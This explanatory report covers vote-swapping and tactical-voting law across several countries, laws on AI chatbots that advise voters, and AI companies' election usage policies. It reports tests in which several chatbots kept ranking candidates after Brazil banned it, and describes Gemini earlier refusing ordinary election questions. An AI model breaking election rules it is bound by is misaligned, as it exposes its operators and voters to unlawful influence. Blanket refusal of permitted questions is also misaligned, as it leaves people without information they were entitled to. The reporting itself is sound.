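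Two federal statutes on vote buying apply in every state. Under section 10307(c) of the U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections*, anyone who pays, offers to pay or accepts payment for voting or registering in a federal election faces up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023) makes it a crime to offer someone an "expenditure" to vote, stay at home, or vote for or against a candidate. The maximum sentence is one year, or two if the offence was wilful.

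Neither statute mentions swaps, and the words "payment" and "expenditure" fit them badly. The Justice Department's 2017 manual for prosecutors describes the bribe under section 10307(c) as anything with monetary value, such as cash, liquor, lottery chances or food stamps. A stranger's promise to vote for Jill Stein has no market price. According to the manual, the law aims to keep commercial considerations out of voting, and vote swaps don't involve any. The manual is only guidance, and the election lawyer Michael Morley has warned that a court could read the statute more broadly. But federal prosecutors would have to depart from their own account of the law to charge an ordinary swapper.

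An organiser could break the law by offering a reward. Section 10307(c) bans paying people to vote, whichever candidate they choose, whenever a federal candidate is on the ballot. A matching site would be paying people to vote if it gave everyone who completed a swap a $10 voucher or entered them in a prize draw. A free ride to the polls is allowed, because it makes voting easier for people who have already decided to vote.

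### Canada

Canadian officials have given a clearer answer than American ones. In September 2008 Mat Savelli, a doctoral student, started a Facebook group to stop Stephen Harper's Conservatives from winning a majority. It listed 41 close districts and encouraged members to swap votes. Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, looked into the group and concluded that online vote swapping was not illegal in itself (Geist, 2008, *Elections Canada Says Online Vote Swapping Legal*).

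The agency's spokesman, James Hale, told CTV News that people may encourage others to vote a certain way and invite them to join an organised tactical voting plan. But he said no money or other "material benefit" can change hands, and that using false or multiple identities to trick people into voting for a candidate is an offence. Another official, Dorothy Sitek, took the same position during a later campaign against Harper, according to Global News.

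This is Elections Canada's reading of the law. A separate official, the Commissioner of Canada Elections, investigates offences, and a judge could disagree with both. Parliament has also rewritten parts of the law since 2008. The bribery section of the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2026) makes it an offence to offer or accept "a bribe" to influence a vote, but doesn't define the word. The Government of Canada's 2019 version applied only during an election period, while the ban has applied all year since 18 June 2026. Nothing in the new wording suggests that a promised vote is a bribe, so Elections Canada's view should still hold. But a matching service that offers gifts for early sign-ups can no longer defend itself by saying that the election period hadn't started.

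Canada's rules on deception may matter more to swappers. The Government of Canada's current text makes it illegal to influence someone's vote "by any pretence or contrivance". That plainly covers a Conservative who poses as a Green to collect Liberal votes. It may also cover an ordinary swapper who never meant to keep his promise, although his intent would be very hard to prove. Someone who sincerely agreed and then changed his mind has probably done nothing illegal.

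In Canada, vote-swapping partners may tell each other how they voted once they have left the polling station, but they can't legally prove it with a photograph. The Government of Canada's ballot-secrecy rules forbid people to photograph a marked ballot or show such a photograph to anyone else, with narrow exceptions for voters with visual impairments and for legal proceedings.

### Britain and Banksy's prints

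Britain's main election statute, the Representation of the People Act 1983, is worded much like California's code. Under section 113, a voter who accepts or agrees to accept "any money, gift, loan or valuable consideration" in return for voting commits bribery, which carries a maximum sentence of a year in prison. Kleinfeld's argument would therefore apply in Britain too, and Britain has no First Amendment to override the statute.

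There are good arguments against counting a swapped vote as "valuable consideration". The phrase appears in a list with money, gifts, loans and jobs, and courts usually read a general phrase in light of the specific ones around it. The Human Rights Act 1998 also requires judges to interpret statutes, as far as possible, in a way that respects freedom of expression. No British court appears to have ruled on the question. Swap My Vote considers its service legal because partners exchange only trust. Its opinion isn't independent, but the site has operated openly since 2015, apparently without any prosecution.

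Section 66 of the same act, which protects the secrecy of the ballot, makes it an offence to induce a voter to display a marked ballot paper so as to reveal whom they voted for, punishable by up to six months in prison. A swapper who demands a photograph as proof may therefore commit a crime even if the swap is legal. Swap My Vote advises against photographing ballots, which protects both its users and the site.

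In June 2017, the artist Banksy made an offer that conflicted with both sections. He promised a free print to people in six constituencies around Bristol who voted against the Conservatives and sent him a photograph of their ballot paper as proof. The police received complaints, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, warned him that the offer could invalidate the result. He withdrew the offer two days before the election and called it "ill-conceived and legally dubious".

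Like many swap organisers, Banksy wanted to help people defeat a Conservative. But unlike a vote swap, his offer would have given voters an object they could sell, whoever won the election, and given him proof of how they had voted. Buying votes works much better with proof, which is one reason countries adopted the secret ballot.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's bribery law has the widest wording of the five. Section 326 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918 makes it an offence to ask for or receive "any property or benefit of any kind" on the understanding that it will influence one's vote, or to promise someone such a benefit in order to influence theirs. The maximum prison sentence is two years. A promised vote could well count as a benefit. The section exempts declarations of public policy and promises of public action, which protects candidates' manifestos but probably not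 a private deal between two voters.

But a literal reading of that section could also outlaw "preference deals", a routine part of Australian politics in which parties agree to recommend each other on the cards they hand to voters. The section covers benefits given in return for influencing other people's preferences, so these deals would seem to be bribery if a political favour counts as a benefit. Nobody treats them as bribery, which suggests that "benefit" has a narrower meaning. But no Australian court appears to have decided the point, so an organiser there would need legal advice more than one in Canada would.

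Australians also have little reason to swap. They rank the candidates for the House of Representatives, so a Green supporter can put the Greens first and Labor second, and the vote passes to Labor if the Greens are eliminated.

New Zealand's Electoral Act 1993 took its bribery offence from British law, including the phrase "valuable consideration", so it has the same uncertainty. Swapping is also of limited use there. Each voter has one vote for a party and one for a local member. Party votes largely determine each party's share of the seats and count equally wherever the voter lives, so two people who swap them achieve nothing. They could gain something by swapping their local votes.

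Timing is a bigger problem for organisers in New Zealand, where the law bans most attempts to influence voters on polling day. British and American matching services send reminders and pair last-minute voters that day. A New Zealand voter who posts a picture of a completed ballot on polling day also risks breaking the law.

### Rules for campaign groups

Even where vote swapping is legal, a group that organises it can break campaign law. Many countries regulate groups that spend money to influence an election without standing candidates, known as third parties in Canadian and British law. These groups may have to register, publish their accounts and refuse foreign money. The rules depend mainly on how much a group spends and whether it takes sides, so they don't affect two friends who swap votes but might affect a large matching service.

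In the United States, a group generally has to register as a political committee if its main purpose is to influence federal elections and it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year. Landslide PAC, which ran Swap Your Vote, was such a committee. Make Mine Count cost $1,310, which is over that threshold, but federal rules exempt most unpaid political work on the internet, including the cost of running a website. Foreign nationals may volunteer but may not spend money to influence American elections.

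Britain regulates spending that people could reasonably regard as intended to help or harm particular parties or groups of candidates. At the 2024 election, a campaign group had to notify the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 on this across the country, and foreign groups could spend no more than £700. Best for Britain's seat-by-seat recommendations were clearly campaigning. Swap My Vote has a better case for exemption because supporters of any party can use it, although people could dispute an exemption for a site used almost entirely by opponents of the Conservatives.

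Canada has the most detailed rules on foreign involvement. A foreigner who lives abroad may tell Canadians how to vote, but may not knowingly spend money to directly promote or oppose a candidate or party. An American group that paid for a website to help Canadians swap votes against the Conservatives would run a serious risk of breaking the law. Savelli started his Facebook group from Romania, but the ban doesn't apply to Canadian citizens abroad, and he planned to vote himself.

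The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) tightens the rules for third parties. It bans cryptocurrency contributions to them and forbids foreign entities to give them services as well as money for partisan activities. Most registered third parties must also fund their campaigning with contributions from Canadian citizens and permanent residents. A foreign company counts as a foreign entity if it does no business in Canada, or if influencing voters is one of its main activities there. A Canadian swap site could therefore probably keep using an American company's ordinary web hosting, but not a matching system that a foreign campaign group built for it.

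### Russia and Hong Kong

Some governments punish people for coordinating votes even when nobody swaps or sells one. In Russia, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny launched a tactical voting project called Smart Voting in 2018. His team picked the candidate in each district who seemed most likely to beat the ruling party, United Russia, and voters looked up the name online or in an app. Best for Britain offered much the same service in 2019. For Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, more than half of the candidates Smart Voting recommended were Communists, whom many of Navalny's supporters would never have chosen otherwise.

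The Russian authorities obstructed organised tactical voting without a law against it. In June 2021 a Moscow court declared Navalny's organisations "extremist", which made it dangerous to work with them, and the state internet regulator then blocked the Smart Voting website. Apple and Google removed the app from their Russian stores on 17 September, the day voting began. The New York Times reported that officials had threatened to prosecute named Google employees in Russia. The companies had resisted earlier demands, but they couldn't protect their local staff.

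Hong Kong's opposition parties faced the same coordination problem as the voters in the 21-voter example, because too many candidates would split their vote. In July 2020 they held an unofficial primary to decide who should stand, and about 600,000 people took part. Benny Tai, a law professor who had run a tactical voting scheme at the 2016 election, helped organise it. He hoped the opposition would win a legislative majority and veto the government's budget, which under Hong Kong's constitution could eventually force the chief executive to resign.

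Prosecutors charged 47 organisers and candidates with conspiracy to commit subversion, under the national security law that Beijing had imposed shortly before the primary. Thirty-one pleaded guilty, and in 2024 the judges convicted 14 of the other 16. They sentenced all 45 who had pleaded guilty or been convicted to between four and ten years in prison, and Tai received the longest term. The judges based the convictions on the plan to veto budgets regardless of their merits, and treated the primary as a step towards it. The defendants had argued that the constitution gave legislators the power to reject a budget. The authorities didn't prosecute people merely for voting in the primary.

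In 2021 Hong Kong also made it a crime, during an election period, to publicly encourage people not to vote or to cast blank or spoiled ballots. The maximum sentence is three years. Voters can still legally abstain or cast such ballots. In both places, the legal risk therefore falls mainly on organisers and on the companies and staff who help them.

| Place | Swapping votes | Paying for votes | Proving how you voted | Organising others |
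|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected speech in the Ninth Circuit; unsettled elsewhere | Federal crime, up to five years in prison | State rules on ballot photographs vary | Legal; larger groups may have to register, and foreigners may not spend money |
| Canada | Legal, according to Elections Canada | Crime at any time of year | Illegal to photograph a marked ballot or show the picture | Legal; strict rules on registration, funding and foreign help |
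| Britain | Probably legal; apparently no court ruling | Crime, up to a year in prison | Illegal to induce a voter to display a marked ballot | Legal; larger partisan campaigns must notify the regulator |
| Australia | Unclear, because the law covers a "benefit of any kind" | Crime, up to two years in prison | Secret ballot, so partners can't check | Tactical advice is legal; organising swaps carries the same doubt as swapping |
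| New Zealand | Probably legal; apparently no court ruling | Crime | Risky to post a marked ballot on polling day | Legal before polling day; larger advertisers must register |
| Russia | No known ruling | Crime | Secret ballot, so partners can't check | Dangerous for the opposition; the state treated Smart Voting as extremist |
| Hong Kong | No known ruling | Crime | Illegal to take photographs in a polling station without permission | Dangerous for the opposition; primary organisers went to prison |

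## What do laws say about AI systems that advise people how to vote?

Laws on bribery and campaigning apply to people and organisations, whatever software they use. Very few laws deal specifically with AI systems that recommend candidates. Brazil bans such recommendations, the European Union regulates systems whose makers intend them to influence votes, and the United States has no general rule.

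### Brazil's ban

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections and writes detailed rules for them. On 2 March 2026, seven months before a general election, its judges unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Under the resolution, companies that offer AI systems may not "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates or parties, even if the user asks. They also may not give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone "directly or indirectly". *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reported that the judges wanted to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' free choice.

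The ban applies to companies rather than voters, so a Brazilian can still ask a chatbot whom to vote for and pass on its answer. The resolution also exempts private messages between consenting individuals from the rules on campaigning. A friend may therefore urge you on WhatsApp to vote tactically, which Meta's chatbot in the same app may not do.

### Does the ban cover the "useful vote"?

Brazilians call tactical voting *voto útil*, the "useful vote". They elect presidents and governors in two rounds, unless someone wins more than half the valid votes in the first. People mostly vote tactically in the first round, either to get a candidate into the runoff or to avoid a runoff altogether. In 2022 the campaign of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva urged supporters of a smaller candidate, Ciro Gomes, to switch so that Lula would win outright. He got 48% and had to face Jair Bolsonaro in a second round.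 (Swapping votes for president would achieve nothing in Brazil, because a vote counts the same in every state.)

The resolution doesn't mention the useful vote, but its ban probably covers tactical advice that names a candidate. A chatbot can presumably explain the idea, since that doesn't involve favouring anyone. But if a voter asks which candidate has the best chance of keeping A out of the runoff and the chatbot names B, it suggests B and disfavours A. The words "even if the user asks" seem to rule out the defence that the user supplied the aim.

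Polls are a harder case. A poll ranks the candidates, but a chatbot that reports one is repeating the pollster's ranking rather than making its own, and a judge could reasonably allow that. If a voter already knows which candidate she wants to stop, the latest poll gives her most of what she needs to vote tactically, and even a chatbot that strictly follows the law could give it to her.

### Did the chatbots comply?

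The news agency AFP tested several chatbots a few weeks after the ban, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all still ranked candidates when asked for the best ones (*Chatbots at the ballot box*, 2026). ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options, although Freitas had ruled out running for president. Lula came between second and fifth, and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or didn't appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google said that Gemini's answers depend on users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views. The tests show that chatbots broke the rule, but AFP didn't report how many questions it asked, so it's unclear how often this happens.

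The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) tested seven chatbots for *Boca de IA* (2026), whose name plays on *boca de urna*, canvassing outside polling stations. It ran the tests in March, before the ban, and again in May, about two months after it. The researchers opened a new free account with each service and asked every question in a fresh conversation.

In May they asked 12 questions. Three were about who was running for president, whom to vote for, and who was best. Another three were about the best presidential candidate on crime, on health and on the economy, five were about the best candidate for governor in different states, and one was about whether Brazil's voting machines are reliable. The table shows the share of answers in which each chatbot ranked or prioritised candidates.

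| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The average went up after the ban, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. In March it blocked election questions, and in April Meta replaced the underlying model. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The samples are also tiny. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per chatbot, in which case ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% would be just one extra answer. The researchers also changed some of the questions between rounds. The ban probably didn't make chatbots rank candidates more often, but there is no sign that it stopped them.

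Some of these breaches are debatable. No court had interpreted the ban, so ITS Rio counted any ranking as a breach, whatever the criterion. When asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude declined to name one and then said where the leading candidates stood in the polls, which many people would call a neutral answer. When asked about crime, Grok gave a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record, which breaks the ban on almost any reading. DeepSeek sometimes refused to answer and sent the user to official websites.

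None of the questions was about tactical voting, but some chatbots volunteered information that a tactical voter would want. When asked who was best for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called Freitas the strongest name because he led the polls and a prediction market put his chance of winning at 82.5%. The chatbots also seldom mentioned the smallest parties' presidential candidates, which favours the leading candidates without recommending any.

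### Enforcement in Brazil

The resolution sets no specific penalty for a chatbot that recommends a candidate. Diogo Rais, an election lawyer, told AFP the court could order a daily fine, but the amount isn't fixed in advance and a company could challenge it. Under a cooperation agreement with ITS Rio, the federal prosecution service committed to reviewing the institute's reports on chatbots and contacting any company that breaks the rules (MPF, 2026).

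The court has put more effort into making companies explain how they comply. An ordinance of 27 July (TSE, 2026) required companies whose online services have more than five million monthly users in Brazil, including AI companies, to submit a compliance plan by 16 August. The court can demand a simpler plan from smaller companies. AI companies must describe the technical safeguards that stop their systems from favouring candidates or recommending votes, and state how often they test them.

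If a company doesn't file a plan, the court names the company on the court's website, can demand the information directly, and bars the company from registering to carry paid election advertising. The advertising bar would make no difference to OpenAI and X, because both already ban political adverts in Brazil. Parties and candidates can also take a company to court for breaking the ordinance, and a company with an approved plan is still liable if its chatbot breaks election law.

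Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers Gemini, YouTube and Google's search engine. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) describes several layers of general safeguards rather than a dedicated election filter. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for what other companies' apps display inside ChatGPT, even if they recommend candidates, and treats software that outside developers build on its models as largely outside the plan. A campaign group could therefore use OpenAI's models to build a tactical voting bot that the plan barely covers. The ban would still apply to the group, but a small group wouldn't have to file its own plan unless the court asked for one.

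Ownership also complicates enforcement. In X's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the company's Brazilian subsidiary says it has no technical or legal means of intervening in how Grok works, because a separate company, SpaceXAI, runs it. The subsidiary promises to coordinate with SpaceXAI, but a judge who wanted to change Grok's answers would need the cooperation of a company abroad. Brazilian judges have strong leverage, though, because they can block X. The Supreme Court did so nationwide for more than five weeks in 2024 after the company defied its orders.

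No ruling or fine under the chatbot ban appears to have become public by early December 2026, two months after the first round of voting. The companies have until 19 December to report on how they carried out their plans. They filed those plans three months after ITS Rio's second round of tests, so the test figures can't show whether the plans changed anything.

### Is a ban the right answer?

Several free-speech groups had asked for Brazil's ban, even though it forbids a company to answer a political question. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, written for the free-expression group Artigo 19 and two Brazilian research centres, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) called the ban very welcome. They argued that chatbots invent facts about candidates and deliver them in private, personalised answers that nobody else can check. Critics of a newspaper's endorsement,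 by contrast, can read it.

Their criticism was about enforcement. The resolution didn't clearly require companies to publish their compliance plans, and it tied the plans to registration for selling election adverts, so a company that sold none could avoid filing a plan. The July ordinance dealt with most of this by requiring companies to publish at least part of each plan, and requiring large AI companies to file one whether or not they carry political adverts.

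The case for the ban is weaker than the case for requiring accuracy. A chatbot that gets a candidate's party wrong misleads voters even if it recommends nobody. ITS Rio found factual errors in about 4% of answers in both rounds, and in March Perplexity answered that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026. The ban also prevents a well-informed voter from getting a correct answer to a question about tactics. Its main advantage is that a regulator can check for a recommendation much more easily than for subtle bias. But recommendations can also be hard to identify, as ITS Rio found when it had to decide what counts as a ranking.

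### The European Union's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act allows voting advice but classifies some systems that give it as "high-risk". Point 8(b) of Annex III applies this label to systems "intended to be used for influencing" the result of an election or how people vote, but not to tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, provide for human oversight and register it in an EU database.

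Whether a chatbot falls into this category depends on what it is "intended" to do, which the Act defines by what its provider says in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A bot that a campaign group launched to tell people how to keep a party out of power would clearly qualify. An AI service that matches vote swappers probably would too, since its purpose is to get people to vote differently.

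A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini almost certainly doesn't qualify. Its maker offers it for writing, coding and thousands of other tasks, and voting advice doesn't become its intended purpose just because people predictably ask for it. A company would have a weaker case if it added a feature designed to help people pick a party. If a campaign group turns a general chatbot into a tactical voting adviser, the group becomes the provider under Article 25 of the Act and takes on the provider's duties.

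These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will not be in force when France elects a president in spring 2027, in a two-round system where the *vote utile* (tactical vote) is a familiar tactic.

Some other parts of the Act already apply, including a ban on AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, which include harmful manipulation under the EU's code of practice. These rules could cover a chatbot that secretly steered millions of users towards one party, but not one that honestly told a voter which candidate was second in the polls.

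### The gap between two European laws

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large" to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to elections, regardless of what the company intends. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

But that law regulates intermediaries, which carry, store or help people find other people's content. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it doesn't fit the definition well. In 2024, the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about the election risks of Bing's AI features. It could do so because it had designated Bing as a very large search engine. It would have had a much weaker legal basis for asking about a stand-alone chatbot, even one that gave voters the same answers.

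A general chatbot that recommends a party can avoid the strictest duties of the EU's AI Act, because nobody designed it to influence votes, and those of the Digital Services Act, because it isn't an intermediary. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties may still apply to some chatbots that search the web. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the Act's threshold for those duties, and the European Commission began to examine whether to designate the feature under the Act. Designation might still leave out answers that ChatGPT gives without searching, and voters may not notice which kind of answer they are getting.

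### The United States

No U.S. federal or state law appears to prohibit a chatbot from recommending a candidate. Rules on AI in elections mostly target deception. More than half the states restrict misleading AI-generated images, video or audio in campaigns, and federal rules on automated calls cover AI-generated voices. Under a 2025 executive order, federal agencies may buy only politically neutral language models, but the order doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

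Officials can try to use general laws instead. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that this might be a deceptive business practice. A ranking on such a contested question seems unlikely to be false advertising, but a company could stop ranking politicians to avoid a legal dispute.

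A ban like Brazil's would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't punish a newspaper editor for urging people on election day to vote a certain way. A law that let chatbots recommend restaurants but not candidates would also restrict speech based on its subject, which courts rarely allow.

Judges haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that they do. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right may matter more for tactical voting advice, because a voter who asks for it wants political information, regardless of who or what produces it.

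### Would the First Amendment protect an AI matching service?

Someone who runs a vote-swapping website that uses AI to pair voters has a strong claim to protection, at least in the states where *Porter v. Bowen* is binding. The websites in that case also used software to match voters in 2000, and better software doesn't change what the organiser is expressing or what the voters tell each other.

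The claim is weaker for a general assistant that pairs people for any purpose they request. The judges in that case relied partly on the political views that the websites themselves expressed, and such an assistant expresses none. Voters would still have their own right to find each other and talk, and a court would probably give that right considerable weight.

Legal protection is most doubtful when AI agents negotiate a swap and the two voters never speak, because much of what the court protected was conversation between citizens. A state would also have a better argument for requiring identity checks, since agents make fraud easier to automate.

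Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to deliberately mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. An agent that poses as a Green voter in Michigan to win over a Californian would probably put its operator in breach of that law, but an agent that openly says it is acting for a real voter would not.

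## What do AI companies' election rules allow?

An AI company's usage policy is the set of rules people accept when they use its models. It mainly restricts the company's customers, including developers who build apps on the models, whereas Brazil's ban restricts the companies themselves. Customers who break the rules can lose their accounts. A chatbot's answers depend on its training and instructions, so it may refuse a request that its maker's policy allows.

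Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI don't mention tactical voting or vote swapping in their policies. What they allow depends on their general rules about campaigning, deception and privacy, which differ a lot between companies.

### Anthropic gives up its ban on campaigning

Anthropic, which makes Claude, at first banned people from using it for political campaigning or lobbying. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (Anthropic, 2024) explained that generative AI was new and the company wanted to be cautious.

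Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, banned users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, and counted "soliciting votes" as promotion. Read literally, the ban covered even a Labour supporter in Cheltenham who wanted Claude to polish a message asking a stranger to vote Labour in Warwick and Leamington. It didn't clearly cover a voter who wanted advice about her own ballot, because she wasn't promoting anyone.

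Anthropic had dropped the general ban by the 15 September 2025 version of its rules (the date comes from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms). The rules now allowed honest campaigning but banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" and "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity". A service that matches vote swappers solicits votes systematically, and Bill Jones, the Californian official who threatened the swap sites of 2000, would no doubt have thought that it undermined elections.

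Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* has neither clause. According to ConductAtlas, it took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections.

| Use of Claude | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly promoting a candidate | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Asking many people for their votes | Banned | Banned if it could undermine election integrity | No specific ban |
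| Using personal profiles to target voters | Banned as campaigning | Banned | No specific ban |
| Mass automated messages that hide their AI origin | Banned as campaigning | Banned | Banned |
| Misleading people about candidates or voting | Banned | Banned | Banned |

### Targeting voters with Claude

Suppose a Labour campaign in a marginal seat has compiled a list of Green supporters by knocking on doors. It asks Claude to pick out those most likely to vote tactically and write each one a different appeal. The 2025 policy barred this, but the current one appears to allow it.

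Users still may not break privacy laws, or collect private information or track someone's online activity without consent. A campaign that had Claude read people's social media posts and guess whom they support would probably break the rule on tracking. Privacy law is a bigger obstacle in Europe, where political opinions have special legal protection, than in the United States, where campaigns can easily get lists of registered voters.

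Anthropic also bans compiling profiles of people without their consent for third parties, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Honest campaigning is no longer a prohibited use, so this clause doesn't replace the old one. Anthropic may only have meant to tidy up overlapping rules, but a customer who reads the current text has no reason to think that honest targeting is forbidden.

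### What Anthropic still forbids

Most of Anthropic's remaining election rules concern deception. Users may not invent supporters, hide who is paying for a message, impersonate a campaign, or spread false information about candidates, parties or voting procedures. They also may not disrupt the running of an election, or use deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. Honest advice about tactical voting doesn't break that last rule, because people who follow it still vote.

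The ban on false information matters for tactical voting because campaigns have a reason to exaggerate their chances. A party in a distant third place isn't allowed to use Claude to write leaflets claiming that only its candidate can beat the Conservative. Someone who poses as a Green voter to collect swaps would break the rule against fake personas.

Another clause forbids publishing web content that misrepresents its origin to influence search engines and AI systems. Otherwise, a party could set up a dozen fake local news sites that all report its candidate in second place. Chatbots searching the web for the state of the race might then direct tactical voters to the wrong candidate, even though those voters would never see the fake sites.

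Anthropic bans mass calls and messages to voters only when they "conceal their artificial origin", and it requires public chatbots and agents to disclose that they are AI. A campaign group could therefore use Claude to run a chatbot that urges people to vote tactically for named candidates, as long as the chatbot is truthful and discloses that it is an AI. On the same terms, a matching service could use Claude to introduce people who want to swap votes to each other.

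The service would have to be more careful with legal questions. Anthropic classes legal advice to an individual as high-risk, along with medical and financial advice, and requires a qualified person to review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. Voting advice isn't on the list. So a swap site could let Claude tell a Pennsylvanian whom to vote for, but a qualified person would have to check any answer about whether her own swap is legal. Claude could still explain what *Porter v. Bowen* decided without that review, because general information about the law is exempt.

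Anthropic's policy also forbids anything illegal under local law, such as a matching service that pays people to vote or a Brazilian company's Claude-based chatbot that recommends candidates.

### OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging

The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibits using the company's services for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). OpenAI defines "campaigning" narrowly, though the ban on it looks as broad as Anthropic's in 2024.

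OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the advocacy is only implied. The ban applies to every user, whether a volunteer or a presidential campaign. OpenAI wants the ban to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

OpenAI kept the ban through the midterms. In its October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it repeated that campaigns may use its tools for "human-directed work", such as internal briefings, planning and translation. It also bans political adverts in ChatGPT, so a tactical voting group can't advertise there.

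The help page gives examples of both kinds of use:

| Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|
| Summarising polls for a campaign's own staff | Writing campaign emails or texts at scale |
| Analysing data to plan a campaign | Choosing which voter should get which message |
| Writing code | Building a public campaign chatbot |
| Drafting a speech that a person will give | Connecting campaign content to tools that send it out |

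Human review doesn't make a banned use acceptable. OpenAI forbids individualised campaign messages even if somebody reads each one before sending it.

OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". It tells campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a process that mass-produces, adapts or automatically sends messages. The size of the audience seems to matter less. A candidate may give a ChatGPT-drafted speech to a million television viewers, but a volunteer may not use ChatGPT to write 500 emails that each appeal to a different voter's worries. That distinction makes sense if the danger is that AI makes it easy to tailor persuasion to each voter, since everyone watching a speech hears the same message.

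These rules matter more because OpenAI has cut back on one kind of testing. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that the company would no longer test models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people on a scale that might swing elections. Instead, it would rely on its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use the models after release.

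### Tactical voting advice under OpenAI's rules

Advising one voter seems to be allowed. Someone in Cheltenham who asks ChatGPT which candidate can beat the Conservative isn't producing a message for anyone else, and one answer to one person isn't advice at scale. OpenAI also wants people to be able to "learn about, explore, and discuss political issues" with its tools. If 100,000 voters asked the same question, the answers together might move as many votes as a campaign, but no user would have broken the rule.

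A group like Best for Britain, whose website urges tactical votes for a named candidate in each seat, could use ChatGPT for only some of its work. Its staff could use it to analyse polls, discuss which party to back in each constituency, and write the code for a page where people enter their postcode. They couldn't have it write hundreds of local pages telling readers to vote Labour in one seat and Liberal Democrat in another, because that is campaign messaging adapted to different audiences. They also couldn't put a chatbot on the site to answer voters' questions.

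OpenAI therefore forbids the kind of bot that its Brazilian compliance plan barely covers. Somewhat oddly, a voter who wants to stop the Conservatives can ask ChatGPT directly, but a campaign group can't offer the same answer from the same model on its website. The difference is that the group chose the aim and is trying to persuade others to share it.

### Is a neutral matching service a campaign?

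OpenAI's definition of campaigning requires advocacy for or against someone. People who use a service like Swap My Vote already have their own preferences, so the service doesn't tell them whom to support. On this reading, an AI system that introduces those users to each other isn't campaigning.

There is also a case that OpenAI's rules prohibit the service. Each introduction is in effect a request for a vote, and the service would send thousands and decide who gets which. OpenAI bans public-facing campaign systems that interact with voters, and says that advocacy may be implied. If nearly all the users want to defeat the same party, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the service exists to defeat it.

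The definition favours the neutral service because it depends on advocacy rather than contact with voters. But the wording is loose, so an organiser would be wise to first ask OpenAI, which can grant exceptions to specific partners. Swap Your Vote would have a much weaker case because it openly sought votes for Kamala Harris in swing states.

OpenAI's usage policies also forbid using its models to infer sensitive attributes, so a vote-swapping service shouldn't use ChatGPT to guess strangers' politics and then contact likely swappers. Matching people who have volunteered their preferences avoids this problem.

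An organiser could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking ChatGPT to write ordinary matching software, like that used by the vote-swapping sites of 2000, and then running the service without AI. OpenAI allows campaigns to use its tools for coding.

A voter who only wants help writing to a possible swap partner should be fine. The help page lists "posts" and "direct messages" among banned campaign content, but as examples of messaging at scale, which doesn't include a single note.

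### Google lets Gemini talk about elections again

Google used to restrict Gemini's answers about elections. It announced the limits for the United States in December 2023, and AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024) described their extension to the rest of the world the following March. Gemini referred users who asked about Joe Biden and Donald Trump to Google Search. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reported that Gemini also declined to discuss the shooting because it couldn't help with "elections and political figures".

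Gemini now answers election questions. Technology policy analyst Tim Bernard found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, both did so in June. Google's ordinary search page still left out AI summaries on elections.

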